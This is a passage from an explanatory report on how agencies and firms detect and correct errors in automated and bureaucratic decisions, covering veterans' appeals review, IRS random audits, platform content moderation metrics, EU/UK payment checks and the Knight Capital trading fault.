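Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme was probably ineffective by design, because correcting errors conflicted with reporting high accuracy. Every error the attorneys flagged lowered the accuracy figure the Board published. Suppose the court would reject the reasoning in 30 of 100 drafts (the 30 is invented). If the attorneys were as strict as the court, they would write 30 memos, and the Board would have to report 70% accuracy. If they wrote a sixth as many memos, or five, the Board could report 95%, and at least 25 defective decisions would go out.

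The rules that Curda describes make a low count of flagged errors likely. The attorneys may flag only errors that the Board considers "undebatable", out of respect for the judges' independence. A majority of the attorneys and their chief must agree before anyone sends a memo. The judge can then ignore the memo, and GAO found that the Board didn't check whether judges corrected their drafts.

In 2002, GAO had criticised the Board's measure for the opposite fault. The Board understated its accuracy by counting errors in a decision's format, which would never cause the court to send a case back. GAO's advice to leave out trivial errors was reasonable. But an agency that grades itself benefits each time it narrows what counts as an error, even when the errors it leaves out matter to the court.

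David Ames, one of the study's authors, used to run the quality review office. SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* quotes him as finding it "increasingly difficult to shake the suspicion that our work was not benefiting veterans". His account is well informed, although he is also criticising a former employer. One remedy would be to separate the two jobs, with some attorneys grading a random sample by the court's standard to produce the published figure and others writing memos that don't affect anyone's score.

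Even a good memo may not help a judge who has too little time. Board judges had to decide 25–30 cases a week, or well over a thousand a year. The Social Security Administration, whose cases differ from the Board's, capped its judges at 960 cases a year in 2013 to help improve quality, according to the draft study for ACUS.

### Restaurant inspectors who compared notes

Review worked better in King County, which includes Seattle. Food-safety inspectors there apply a code based on a federal model of nearly 800 pages, and they disagreed about how serious a risk was and which rule it broke. According to Stanford Law School, a trial that began in 2014 randomly assigned half of the inspectors to peer review. Those inspectors spent one day a week for 16 weeks with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading inspections, and each scored the violations independently.

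Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, analysed over 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups carried out alone. Peer review led inspectors to detect and score 17–19% more violations. Because they were working alone, the increase shows that they had changed how they judged later cases. The veterans' study was not designed to detect such a change.

Inspectors also became more consistent. According to Stanford Lawyer, the law school's magazine, this was because inspectors who had been reluctant to cite violations began citing more. One inspector, quoted on the blog Notice & Comment, said staff had thought they knew the code, and comparing assessments was a "wake-up call". The county has made peer review standard practice.

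A higher count of citations doesn't prove greater accuracy, since some of the new citations may have been unjustified, and the trial had no equivalent of the veterans' court to settle which inspector was right. But the two inspectors looked at the same kitchen and could discuss why their scores differed, and their disagreements weren't used to calculate a published accuracy rate. A Board judge, by contrast, received a memo only about errors that a committee considered beyond debate, so the attorneys didn't comment on the doubtful cases, where judges probably had the most to learn.

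The success may not carry over to other work. Ho and Ouellette (2020), in *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tested outside peer review of patent applications. Examiners searched the scientific literature more and granted fewer applications at the first attempt, but the effects were much weaker and the costs much higher than earlier research had suggested.

### Random audits of tax returns

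Inspectors can change their minds after a conversation, but software changes only when someone rewrites it or trains it on new data. If that data comes from audits, how the auditors chose their cases affects what the software can learn.

Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS on this problem in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The IRS's operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax due, and examine only particular issues. Its research audits cover a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, and examiners check each return almost line by line.

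The research audits have two main uses. They let the IRS estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay, which it put at $441 billion in 2019. They also supply the data for a scoring formula that predicts which returns an audit would change significantly. Returns with high scores are more likely to get an operational audit. The IRS doesn't use operational audits to estimate the formula or the part of the tax gap that comes from misreported individual income.

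Ignoring most of the IRS's audits makes sense because the agency's earlier choices determine which returns have a "label", the correct answer from which a model learns. The agency learns the correct tax only for returns it audits, so it has the same selective-labels problem as a bank that refuses loans. Operational audits are also narrow, which makes the problem worse because even an audited return has labels only for the issues the auditor examined.

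### A worked example with two groups

Suppose 100,000 people file tax returns, 20,000 in group A and 80,000 in group B. In group A, 10% of the returns are wrong, and in group B, 5% are, so there are 2,000 errors in A and 4,000 in B. A model trained on old cases rates only group A as risky, so the agency conducts all 1,000 of its audits there and finds about 100 errors.

The agency has no evidence about B. If it assumes that B has no errors, it estimates 2,000 errors overall. If it applies A's rate to everyone, it estimates 10,000. The actual number is 6,000, which the agency can't learn by auditing more of A. The model will also look accurate, because every error in its new training data comes from the group it already rated as risky.

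Now suppose the agency draws 800 returns at random from A and 200 from B. On average, the auditors find 80 errors in A and 10 in B. Each return in A had a 1 in 25 chance of selection, so each error found there stands for 25. Each return in B had a 1 in 400 chance, so each error there stands for 400. The estimate is

80 × 25 + 10 × 400 = 6,000

Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting. It works only if every return has some chance of selection and the agency knows that chance. When the agency audited only group A, returns in group B had no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

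By moving the 200 audits to B, the agency finds about ten fewer errors, since the same audits in A would have found 20. The estimate is also rough, because the auditors might by chance find anywhere from 4 to 16 errors in B, and each one changes the estimated total by 400. But if a new tax dodge tripled the error rate in B to 15%, they would find about 30 errors and could see that something had changed, while an agency that audited only A would see nothing unusual.

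### Balancing revenue against an unbiased estimate

Random audits burden honest taxpayers, who have to document a correct return line by line. Henderson and colleagues therefore asked whether one set of audits could both bring in money and measure the tax gap. They simulated audit selection using the IRS's research audits from 2006 to 2014, for which they already had the results. Each year, a program selected 600 returns out of more than 10,000. It selected them at random for the first two years, then used a model with 500 pieces of information about each return. The program received the results a year later, since real audits take about that long.

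Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, first predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would produce and sorts the returns into bands by predicted amount. It then picks a band at random, with better odds for bands with higher predicted amounts, and draws a return at random from that band. Even a return that looks honest has a known chance of selection, so the results can be weighted as in the example above.

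The table compares this method with simpler ones. Bias is the average error of the estimate over 20 simulation runs, and spread is how much the estimate varied between runs (the standard deviation). Both are percentages of the true average.

| How the program chose returns | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
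| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| The same choices, estimate from the random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Every method that used predictions found more than three times as much unpaid tax as random selection and audited fewer people who owed nothing. The revenue differences among these methods were within the margin of error. Auditing only the returns with the highest predictions gave a badly biased estimate, and adding a few random audits cut the bias by more than half. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its estimate varied a great deal.

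An agency that wanted the smallest typical error would prefer the method in the third row. Its combined error (the square root of the sum of the squares of bias and spread) is about 10%, compared with 25% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues still reject the third method for most public uses because nothing guarantees that its bias will stay small. Auditing 15,000 returns a year instead of 600 should also shrink the spread of their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, to roughly a fifth of its current size, whereas a biased method can remain wrong however many returns the agency audits.

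The simulation probably overstates the performance of the method that used only the highest predictions. That method's predictions were often wrong, so it audited many ordinary returns by accident and learned from them. The researchers warn that these accidental audits may not provide enough information in a larger population. The returns also came from a sample the IRS had already balanced across income groups. The data come from research audits, which may miss income that the richest taxpayers conceal, and the simulation leaves out deterrence. The researchers reported that the IRS was using results from this line of research in its selection methods.

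### From a finding to a repair

A random audit can show that errors are common in group B, but correcting them requires diagnosing the cause, changing the software, testing the change on new cases and reviewing past decisions for the same error.

Reviewers need to know what caused an error to know how to fix it. Suppose that eight of the ten errors in group B involve a new tax credit, and that the model has no information about who claimed it. Its developers then know to add that information, which they couldn't have learned from the error count alone. The Board of Veterans' Appeals often counted errors without studying their causes. Its most common error in cases under the current appeals system, 31% of the total, was sending a case back to the benefits office unnecessarily. Officials suspected that judges were applying rules from the old appeals system but, according to Curda, had not formally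 studied whether this was the cause. SSA, by contrast, mapped errors by judge, which showed whether one judge kept making a mistake or many judges did. In a later update on its recommendations, GAO was still waiting for the Board's written plan to study causes.

Once developers know the cause, they can correct a rule or retrain the model. Retraining on targeted audits alone would bring back the problem of selective labels, so the new data should include the random audits and their weights. Fixing a rule can turn one finding into an improvement in every later case. SSA, for example, has a tool that checks draft decisions for over 30 types of possible error before they go out, according to The Regulatory Review.

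The new version then needs a test on cases that weren't used in the repair. It will probably avoid repeating the ten known errors, because the developers changed it to do so. Next year's random audits are a better test, and they can also show whether the change has made results worse for group A.

Errors may fall after a change even if the change had no effect. Agencies tend to act on the previous year's most common error, and bad luck often contributed to that year's count, so the next year's count may be lower anyway. At the Board, one type of error fell from about 20% of all errors to 4% in one year, and officials didn't know why. King County could tell that peer review had made the difference because half of its inspectors kept working without it. Developers can make the same comparison by applying a new rule to a random half of cases for a while.

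These steps protect future cases, but people already affected by the fault need a review of past decisions. In the tax example, the agency could list every earlier return that claimed the credit and re-examine those it can still legally reopen. Without such a review, many errors can remain. In the 2022 financial year, the Board's attorneys found errors in 144 of 1,779 sampled drafts under the current appeals system. At that rate, about 1,900 of the year's 23,529 such decisions contained an error, so even if all 144 were corrected, veterans would still have received about 1,760 flawed decisions. The most common error was sending a case back to the benefits office unnecessarily, so staff could have started by rereading the year's other decisions that sent cases back.

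## Automated removal of online posts and accounts

Online platforms get more help finding their mistakes than the IRS does, because people whose posts are removed can appeal, while taxpayers seldom point out their own underpayments. Large platforms therefore let software remove posts immediately and rely on appeals and internal samples to find its mistakes. Appeals correct many mistakes but don't reliably show how common mistakes are, and restoring a post or an account repairs only part of the harm.

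### From the upload to the appeal

Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025) describes how Instagram moderates posts in the EU. Software compares posts with material already found to break Meta's rules, and usually removes exact or near-exact copies. An AI model can also detect new violations. It typically leaves a post alone, shows it to fewer people or removes it, but can also pass it to a human reviewer. Posts that are spreading fast, or that concern terrorism or suicide, go to the front of the reviewers' queue.

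Between January and June 2025, Instagram removed 14.3 million items in the EU, not counting advertisements, and software made 12.3 million of those removals (86%). Nearly half of the removals were for spam, and software made almost all of those. Software made only 59% of the removals for bullying and 35% of those for restricted goods, such as drugs and firearms, probably because these cases depend more on context.

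Matching software can repeat a single human mistake many times. If a reviewer wrongly labels a news photograph as terrorist propaganda, the software may remove every copy that anyone posts.

The user gets a notice and can usually appeal. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, the company doesn't allow appeals where there are extreme safety concerns. It also restores some posts after finding mistakes itself.

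### Two samples for two kinds of mistake

Software can remove harmless posts or leave harmful ones up, and a platform needs a separate sample to measure each kind of mistake. Suppose people upload a million posts, 10,000 of which break the rules, and the software removes 8,000. The platform would sample the 8,000 removed posts to estimate how many were harmless, and the 992,000 remaining posts to estimate how many break the rules.

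| | Breaks the rules | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Left up | 2,800 | 989,200 | 992,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of removals that were right, here 90%. Reviewers estimate it by checking a random sample of removed posts. If they checked a random sample of the posts left up, they would find that about 0.28% break the rules.

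Meta measures the violating content that remains by its share of views rather than posts, and calls this measure prevalence. Meta explains that a violating post may get a million views or none. If the 2,800 violating posts in the example each got half as many views as other posts, they would account for about 0.14% of views. Meta also counts the views a post gets before it is removed, so prevalence rises when software acts too slowly as well as when it misses a post.

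Measuring prevalence takes far more work than measuring precision because violations are rare. A sample of 1,000 removals would be enough to estimate the 90% precision to within about two percentage points, but 1,000 views would include only one or two violations on average. For some types of violation, Meta samples more heavily where it expects to find them, and for the rarest it gives only an upper limit. Its example for terrorist propaganda is a limit of 0.04%. By the rule of three, establishing that limit would take about 7,500 randomly drawn views with no violations. The prevalence measure leaves out private messages. Few platforms publish a prevalence measure, and *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) could identify only Facebook, YouTube and Snap as doing so.

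To measure precision, the share of removals that were correct, reviewers label a sample of removed items. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains how the company then estimates the number of harmless items it removed. Meta calculates precision separately for each type of violation, where it has enough samples, and adds up the estimated mistakes. It separates them because spam dominates any overall figure. If 95% of 300 million spam removals were correct, but only 60% of 5 million removals for inciting violence were, overall precision would still be 94%.

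### Why appeals cannot measure the error rate

In the example, the platform removes 800 harmless posts. Some of their owners never notice, and others don't think an appeal is worth the trouble. Suppose 200 of them appeal, as do 300 people whose posts did break the rules, and the platform restores 150 of the harmless posts. It has then reversed 30% of the appealed removals and 1.9% of all removals, but the true error rate is 10%. The 30% depends mostly on who chose to appeal. The 1.9% is too low because it counts every removal that was not reversed as correct.

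Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* says that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in that quarter and reinstated 8.4 million after further review, equal to 4.8% of the number removed. The true error rate could be much higher, because the count leaves out wrongly removed videos that nobody reviewed again. It could also be lower if TikTok had removed many of the reinstated videos in an earlier quarter.

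Successful appeals can prove that a platform is making too many mistakes, even if the people who appeal are unrepresentative of everyone affected. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, uses these appeals to set a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, since each justified reversal corrects one. In its example, a platform that aims for an error rate of at most 3% reverses 47,000 of a million removals. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were unjustified, for example because it restored posts as a gesture of goodwill.

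A low number of reversals on appeal doesn't show that a platform makes few mistakes. Users may have filed few appeals, and a platform can reduce the number of reversals by rejecting more appeals. Only reviewing a random sample of removals can show that the error rate is low.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, allows software to remove a post without a person's approval. Article 17 requires the platform to send the user a statement of reasons, which must mention any use of automation. Article 20 lets the user complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, which the platform can't leave to software alone. The Act therefore guarantees some human involvement after a removal, but only for people who complain, and it doesn't specify how long anyone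 must spend on a case. A user who loses can go to an independent dispute settlement body under Article 21, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

These rights produce many corrections. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and platforms reversed 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who persist that far probably have stronger cases than most, so this rate may not hold for all rejected complaints. Still, internal complaint staff upheld many decisions that an outsider would not have. The staff share the platform's rulebook and training, as Agarwal and colleagues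 note, so they may share its blind spots.

A right to complain is also less useful if people can't easily exercise it. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta puts "confusing" obstacles in the way of users who want to challenge its decisions, according to The Verge's *Instagram and Facebook are breaking the EU’s illegal content rules*. In a separate complaint, the German civil rights group GFF alleges that Instagram breached the duty to give reasons.

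### What the platforms report about their software

The DSA also requires platforms to publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. Since July 2025 they have had to use a common template, and the first reports using it appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures that eight platforms gave for the second half of 2025.

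| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (without ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |

Recall, the share of violating posts that the software catches, is 72% in the worked example. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right, including decisions to leave a post up, and it gives very little information when most posts are harmless. The software in the example would be 99.6% accurate, but even software that never removed anything would be 99% accurate. Facebook can therefore report an accuracy of 100% while its software misses almost half of the violations.

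The platforms probably calculated these figures in different ways. YouTube's recall for ads is 99.96%, so the 0.15% for other content may reflect a different method more than a failure to detect anything. The DSA doesn't define accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a platform could have reviewers recheck a sample, or it could count every decision that no complaint overturned as correct. With the second method, a platform's reported accuracy rises whenever it rejects more complaints. They also cite *From Reports to Reality* (2025), a study of Instagram's DSA data, which found such measures under labels as different as "automation overturn rate" and "specific accuracy".

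Meta has published two very different error rates for Instagram, possibly because they cover different decisions. Its DSA report gives Instagram's automated moderation a precision of 97%, so 3% of removals were wrong. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives a precision of just over 87%, so almost 13% were wrong. The DSA figure covers automated systems in the EU, while the quarterly figure is global and includes decisions by human reviewers.

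Even the volume of automated removals is hard to establish. The eight platforms sent 630 million statements of reasons to the Commission's public database for the same half-year. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although their transparency reports describe extensive automation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual but usually acted on the day the content appeared, a combination that Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible. According to Social Media Today, TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review.

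### What a restored post or account recovers

A successful appeal may not undo all the harm of a removal, depending on what the user lost while waiting. A recipe is just as useful if it is restored a week later, but a post about tonight's concert is of little use tomorrow, and the platform can't bring back the audience it would have had.

Account bans can do more lasting damage. During 2025 many people complained publicly that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, in some cases for alleged child sexual exploitation. Some of them ran businesses through their accounts. Suppose a bakery takes $400 a week in orders through Instagram. A six-week ban costs it $2,400, which it doesn't recover when it gets the account back. If Meta corrected the mistake in two days, the bakery would lose about $115. Restoring the account also does little for someone whose friends or employer have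 heard about an accusation of child sexual exploitation.

Public complaints can't show how many bans were wrong, and neither can Meta's precision figure, which by its published definition concerns removed content. But the number of bans does indicate how many people a small error rate could affect. Meta terminated 43.7 million Instagram accounts in the EU in the first half of 2025, and software made 40.4 million of those decisions. Most came under "account integrity", a category that includes fake accounts, whose removal often harms no real customer or business. Excluding that category and fraud leaves 6.35 million terminations, about half of them automated. If 1% of the 6.35 million were wrong (an invented rate), Meta would have terminated more than 60,000 accounts by mistake in six months.

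According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, will for the first time examine the company's approach to disabling accounts.

### Which decisions can wait for a person

Some posts do most of their harm before a person could review them. Suppose a video of a killing gets 1,000 views in its first hour, and the hourly number then doubles every hour. After ten hours it has about a million views. Instagram's reviewers took a median of 29 hours to act on notices about illegal content in early 2025, and 10.3 hours when the notice came from a "trusted flagger", an organisation whose reports get priority. They may be much faster with a video that is spreading quickly, but nobody can undo the views it has already had. Removing a post before review is easier to reverse in this case, because if software removes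 a news report about the killing by mistake, the report can return the same day.

The argument for reviewing later is weaker when software terminates an account. If the danger is that a post will spread, the platform can hide the post at once and let a person decide whether to close the account. Having people decide first would be impractical for tens of millions of fake accounts, but less so for the rest. Outside account integrity and fraud, software terminated about 3.2 million Instagram accounts in the EU in those six months, or 17,800 a day. At five minutes each, about 210 people working seven hours a day could review them all first. That is a real cost, but Meta could probably afford it, and the reviewers could start with accounts that have a long history or belong to a business.

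Reports that may lead to a police investigation are harder still to take back. In the last quarter of 2025, Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes such reports on to police. If 1% were mistaken, that would be over 26,000, and restoring someone's account doesn't end an investigation. But some reports concern a child in immediate danger, so a slow check could do terrible harm. A sensible compromise would be to have a person quickly check anything new to the system before it is reported, and to skip this check for exact copies of images that people have already confirmed as abuse.

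Platforms can usually delay advertisements for review. Meta says on disinfocode.eu that it reviews every ad before publication and automatically holds it for 24 hours. The review relies mainly on software, but a mistake it catches during the hold never reaches the public.

### Meta's change of January 2025

In January 2025 Meta decided to remove less content. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes the announcement by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Meta would focus its automated filters on illegal content and serious violations, and wait for someone to report a post before acting on lesser ones. It would also require much higher confidence before the filters removed anything. According to EFF, Meta also promised more staff for appeals.

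Raising the confidence score required for removal usually means that the software removes fewer harmless posts but leaves more violating posts up. If the software in the worked example removed only the 4,000 posts with the highest confidence scores, 3,800 of those removals might be right. Precision would rise from 90% to 95%, and the number of harmless posts removed would fall from 800 to 200. But the number of violating posts left up would rise from 2,800 to 6,200.

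Meta's removals fell sharply. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta removed 366 million pieces of spam in the first quarter of 2025, down from 730 million in the previous quarter. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta acted on 3.4 million items of hateful conduct in the first quarter of 2025, down from 7.4 million a year earlier.

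Enforcement mistakes fell too. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company had halved them in the US, and The Post Millennial quotes Meta's next report as putting the reduction at more than 75%. SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that this is partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. The objection is sound, because a platform that makes half as many removals at the same precision also makes half as many mistakes, even though its software is no more accurate. Meta's figures don't show whether precision also rose after the January change, because the company first published global precision only for the third quarter of 2025.

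Precision later improved somewhat. It was just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in that quarter. By the end of June 2026, it averaged around 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). About one removal in 12 on either platform was still wrong. These averages can also hide short failures. In late 2025, a bug very briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. If that lasted three days, it would have added only about 3% to that quarter's total of wrongful removals.

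The evidence on missed violations is mixed. Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most types of violation, which suggests that many of the posts it stopped removing had few viewers or no longer broke the rules. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in violent and graphic content on Facebook to the changes meant to reduce mistakes. Such content later fell from 0.19–0.20% of views to 0.15–0.16% at the end of 2025, then rose to 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026. Over those last six months, it also rose on Instagram, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta attributes the latest increases to real-world events. Adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to using large language models to find violations it had been missing.

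Comparisons over time are difficult because Meta has changed what it measures and how. It relaxed its rules on hate speech in January 2025, so posts that the old rules banned could have become more common even if the measured prevalence of hateful conduct stayed steady. Meta also attributed several increases later that year largely to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. In March 2026 it announced that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence. The fall in nudity appeared in the first report after that announcement, so part of it may be due to the new method.

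## Bank payments and stock orders

A platform can restore a wrongly removed post, but money is often harder to recover, and the time available to recover it depends on how it was sent. A cardholder usually has weeks to dispute a payment. An instant bank transfer reaches the recipient within seconds, who can then spend the money or send it on. A stock order can move the share price as it executes, and the exchange cancels the resulting trades only in narrow circumstances.

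A bank's software can reasonably approve most card payments without human review because cardholders have weeks to dispute them. If a thief uses someone's card, the cardholder sees the payment on a statement, disputes it and gets the money back through a chargeback, which reverses the payment. The thief may already have the goods, so the loss moves to the shop or the bank. Because disputes can arrive weeks later, the bank may also wait that long to learn which of the payments it approved were fraudulent.

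### The EU's check before an instant transfer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) gives banks 10 seconds to complete an instant transfer in euros, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to let customers send these transfers since 9 October 2025, and banks in other member states have until 9 July 2027 to do the same. A person can't investigate a transfer in 10 seconds, so the regulation requires a check before the sender authorises it.

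The sender types a name and an account number, and the bank compares the name with the one on the account. If the two almost match, the bank shows the sender the account holder's name. If they don't match, it warns that the money may go to someone else, but the sender can still pay. A bank that fails to do the check properly must refund a transfer that goes to the wrong account as a result, but a bank that does it properly isn't liable for sending money to the account number the customer entered.

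The check works well against typing errors and against fraudsters who email a fake invoice with a builder's name but their own account number. It does nothing when the victim knows the name on the account and wrongly trusts that person, as in many investment scams.

The same regulation also changes how banks check for people under sanctions. Many banks used to compare both parties to every transfer with the sanctions lists. Most matches were false, but staff couldn't clear them within seconds, so the banks rejected the payments. Banks must now check all their customers at least once a day, and again whenever the EU changes its asset-freeze lists. They may not repeat that check during an instant transfer. The review still comes before the payment but no longer has to fit into the 10 seconds.

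### The UK's power to delay a payment

British law gives banks more time to deal with scams that a name check misses. A UK bank must normally get a payment to the recipient by the end of the next business day, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment RPC opinion*. Since 30 October 2024, a bank that suspects fraud by someone other than the payer has been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days. It must establish its grounds for suspicion by the end of the business day after it receives the order, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains.

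The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British financial firms. Its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets out how banks should use this power to delay payments. An unusual payment is a reason to ask questions, but the bank needs objective facts before it can delay the payment, so a high fraud score alone may not be enough. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and use the time to contact the customer or others who may know more, such as the police. It may also try to talk the customer out of paying. Banks had asked the FCA to confirm that they could do this, because a victim who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank.

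Delays also affect honest customers. If a delayed payment makes someone late with a credit card bill, the bank must cover the interest and charges, but it doesn't have to compensate a customer who missed an investment opportunity.

As with Medicare's prior authorization, checking first saves the most money per check where errors are common. In an invented example, one transfer in 10,000 is a scam, each scam costs £2,000, and phoning customers stops 80% of scams. Calling about every transfer then saves an average of 16p per call. In a group where one transfer in 20 is a scam, the average saving is £80 per call.

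### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it over $460 million in about 45 minutes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, reconstructed the events in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

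Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once the customer had all the shares requested. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without retesting Power Peg.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, between 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff didn't generally read messages of this type.

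When trading began, the eighth server started running Power Peg without a working counter, so it kept sending orders after customers' orders were filled. While staff looked for the cause, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too. From 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

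Knight first put the loss at $440 million, about $10 million a minute (Popper, 2012). Customers and trading partners lost confidence, and five days after the fault Knight raised $400 million from investors to stay in business, according to Knight Capital Group (2012).

Knight had a form of later review. Senior staff watched a screen that showed the firm's positions after each trade, and they saw a large position growing when the market opened. But the screen had no alarms, didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff also couldn't tell where the position came from, because the account collected trades from several sources.

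Sampling more trades would not have helped. Knight was making about 1,500 wrong trades a second, so with the 5% sample and 80% detection rate from the first section, about a sixtieth of a second's trading would have given reviewers an error they could recognise. Nearly all the damage came from the time people took to understand the fault and stop the orders. An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to its order system. At that morning's average pace, the unwanted positions passed $2 million in about one second.

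### Why most of the trades stood

US exchanges can cancel a trade that is "clearly erroneous". Nasdaq applied this to trades at prices "substantially inconsistent with the market price at the time of execution", according to Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012). The test depends on the price, not on whether the trader meant to place the order, so someone who buys a million shares by mistake at the market price has to keep them.

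The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six of about 150 affected stocks, and within those six only the trades beyond a price set for each stock, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Trading Malfunction Spooks Trading On New York Stock Exchange*. Yet the SEC counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Because of the fault, some other investors got worse prices and some got better ones.

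The rule was deliberately narrow. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, when share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the SEC approved clearer standards that left exchanges less discretion over which trades to cancel (SEC, 2012). Knight wanted to cancel many of its trades, but the SEC held to the rules, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012). The SEC's chairman, Mary Schapiro, later said she had no concrete plan to change the rules, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*.

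Cancelling a trade can harm the other party, which is a good reason to limit cancellation. A pension fund that sold shares to Knight at a fair price may already have spent the money on other shares. Cancelling the sale would pass part of Knight's loss to a fund that had done nothing wrong. Knight could still sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, but at the new prices. Its loss was about 7% of the $6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

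The flash crash also led to rules that interrupt trading. Under a pilot described in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010), exchanges had to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% or more within five minutes. The pause limits further damage without anyone having to decide whose trades were mistakes, but it begins only after the price has moved.

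### Checks before an order reaches the market

The SEC had already required brokers to stop bad orders in advance. Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must be reasonably designed to block orders that

- exceed credit or capital limits set in advance,
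- have an abnormal price or size, either individually or over a short period, or
- appear to be duplicates.

The broker must also review these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

This is prior review of every order, but software does it, so the delay and cost per order are tiny. The software can block an order for a hundred times the usual number of shares without assessing whether the order is wise, but it will pass a normal-sized order for the wrong company.

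Knight had checks at earlier points in its system but not enough at the last one, where orders left for the exchanges. One control limited how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened. Many of the faulty orders would have passed a price check anyway. The error was in the total number of shares sent out, and comparing that total with the number customers had requested would have revealed it almost immediately.

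When the rule came into force, Knight's compliance staff mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't ask what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one desk kept using test data when real trading resumed. Knight repaired that desk's system but didn't consider whether other systems could also send mistaken orders. It paid $12 million to settle the charges over the August fault, in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013).

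### When can a bank automate its fraud decisions?

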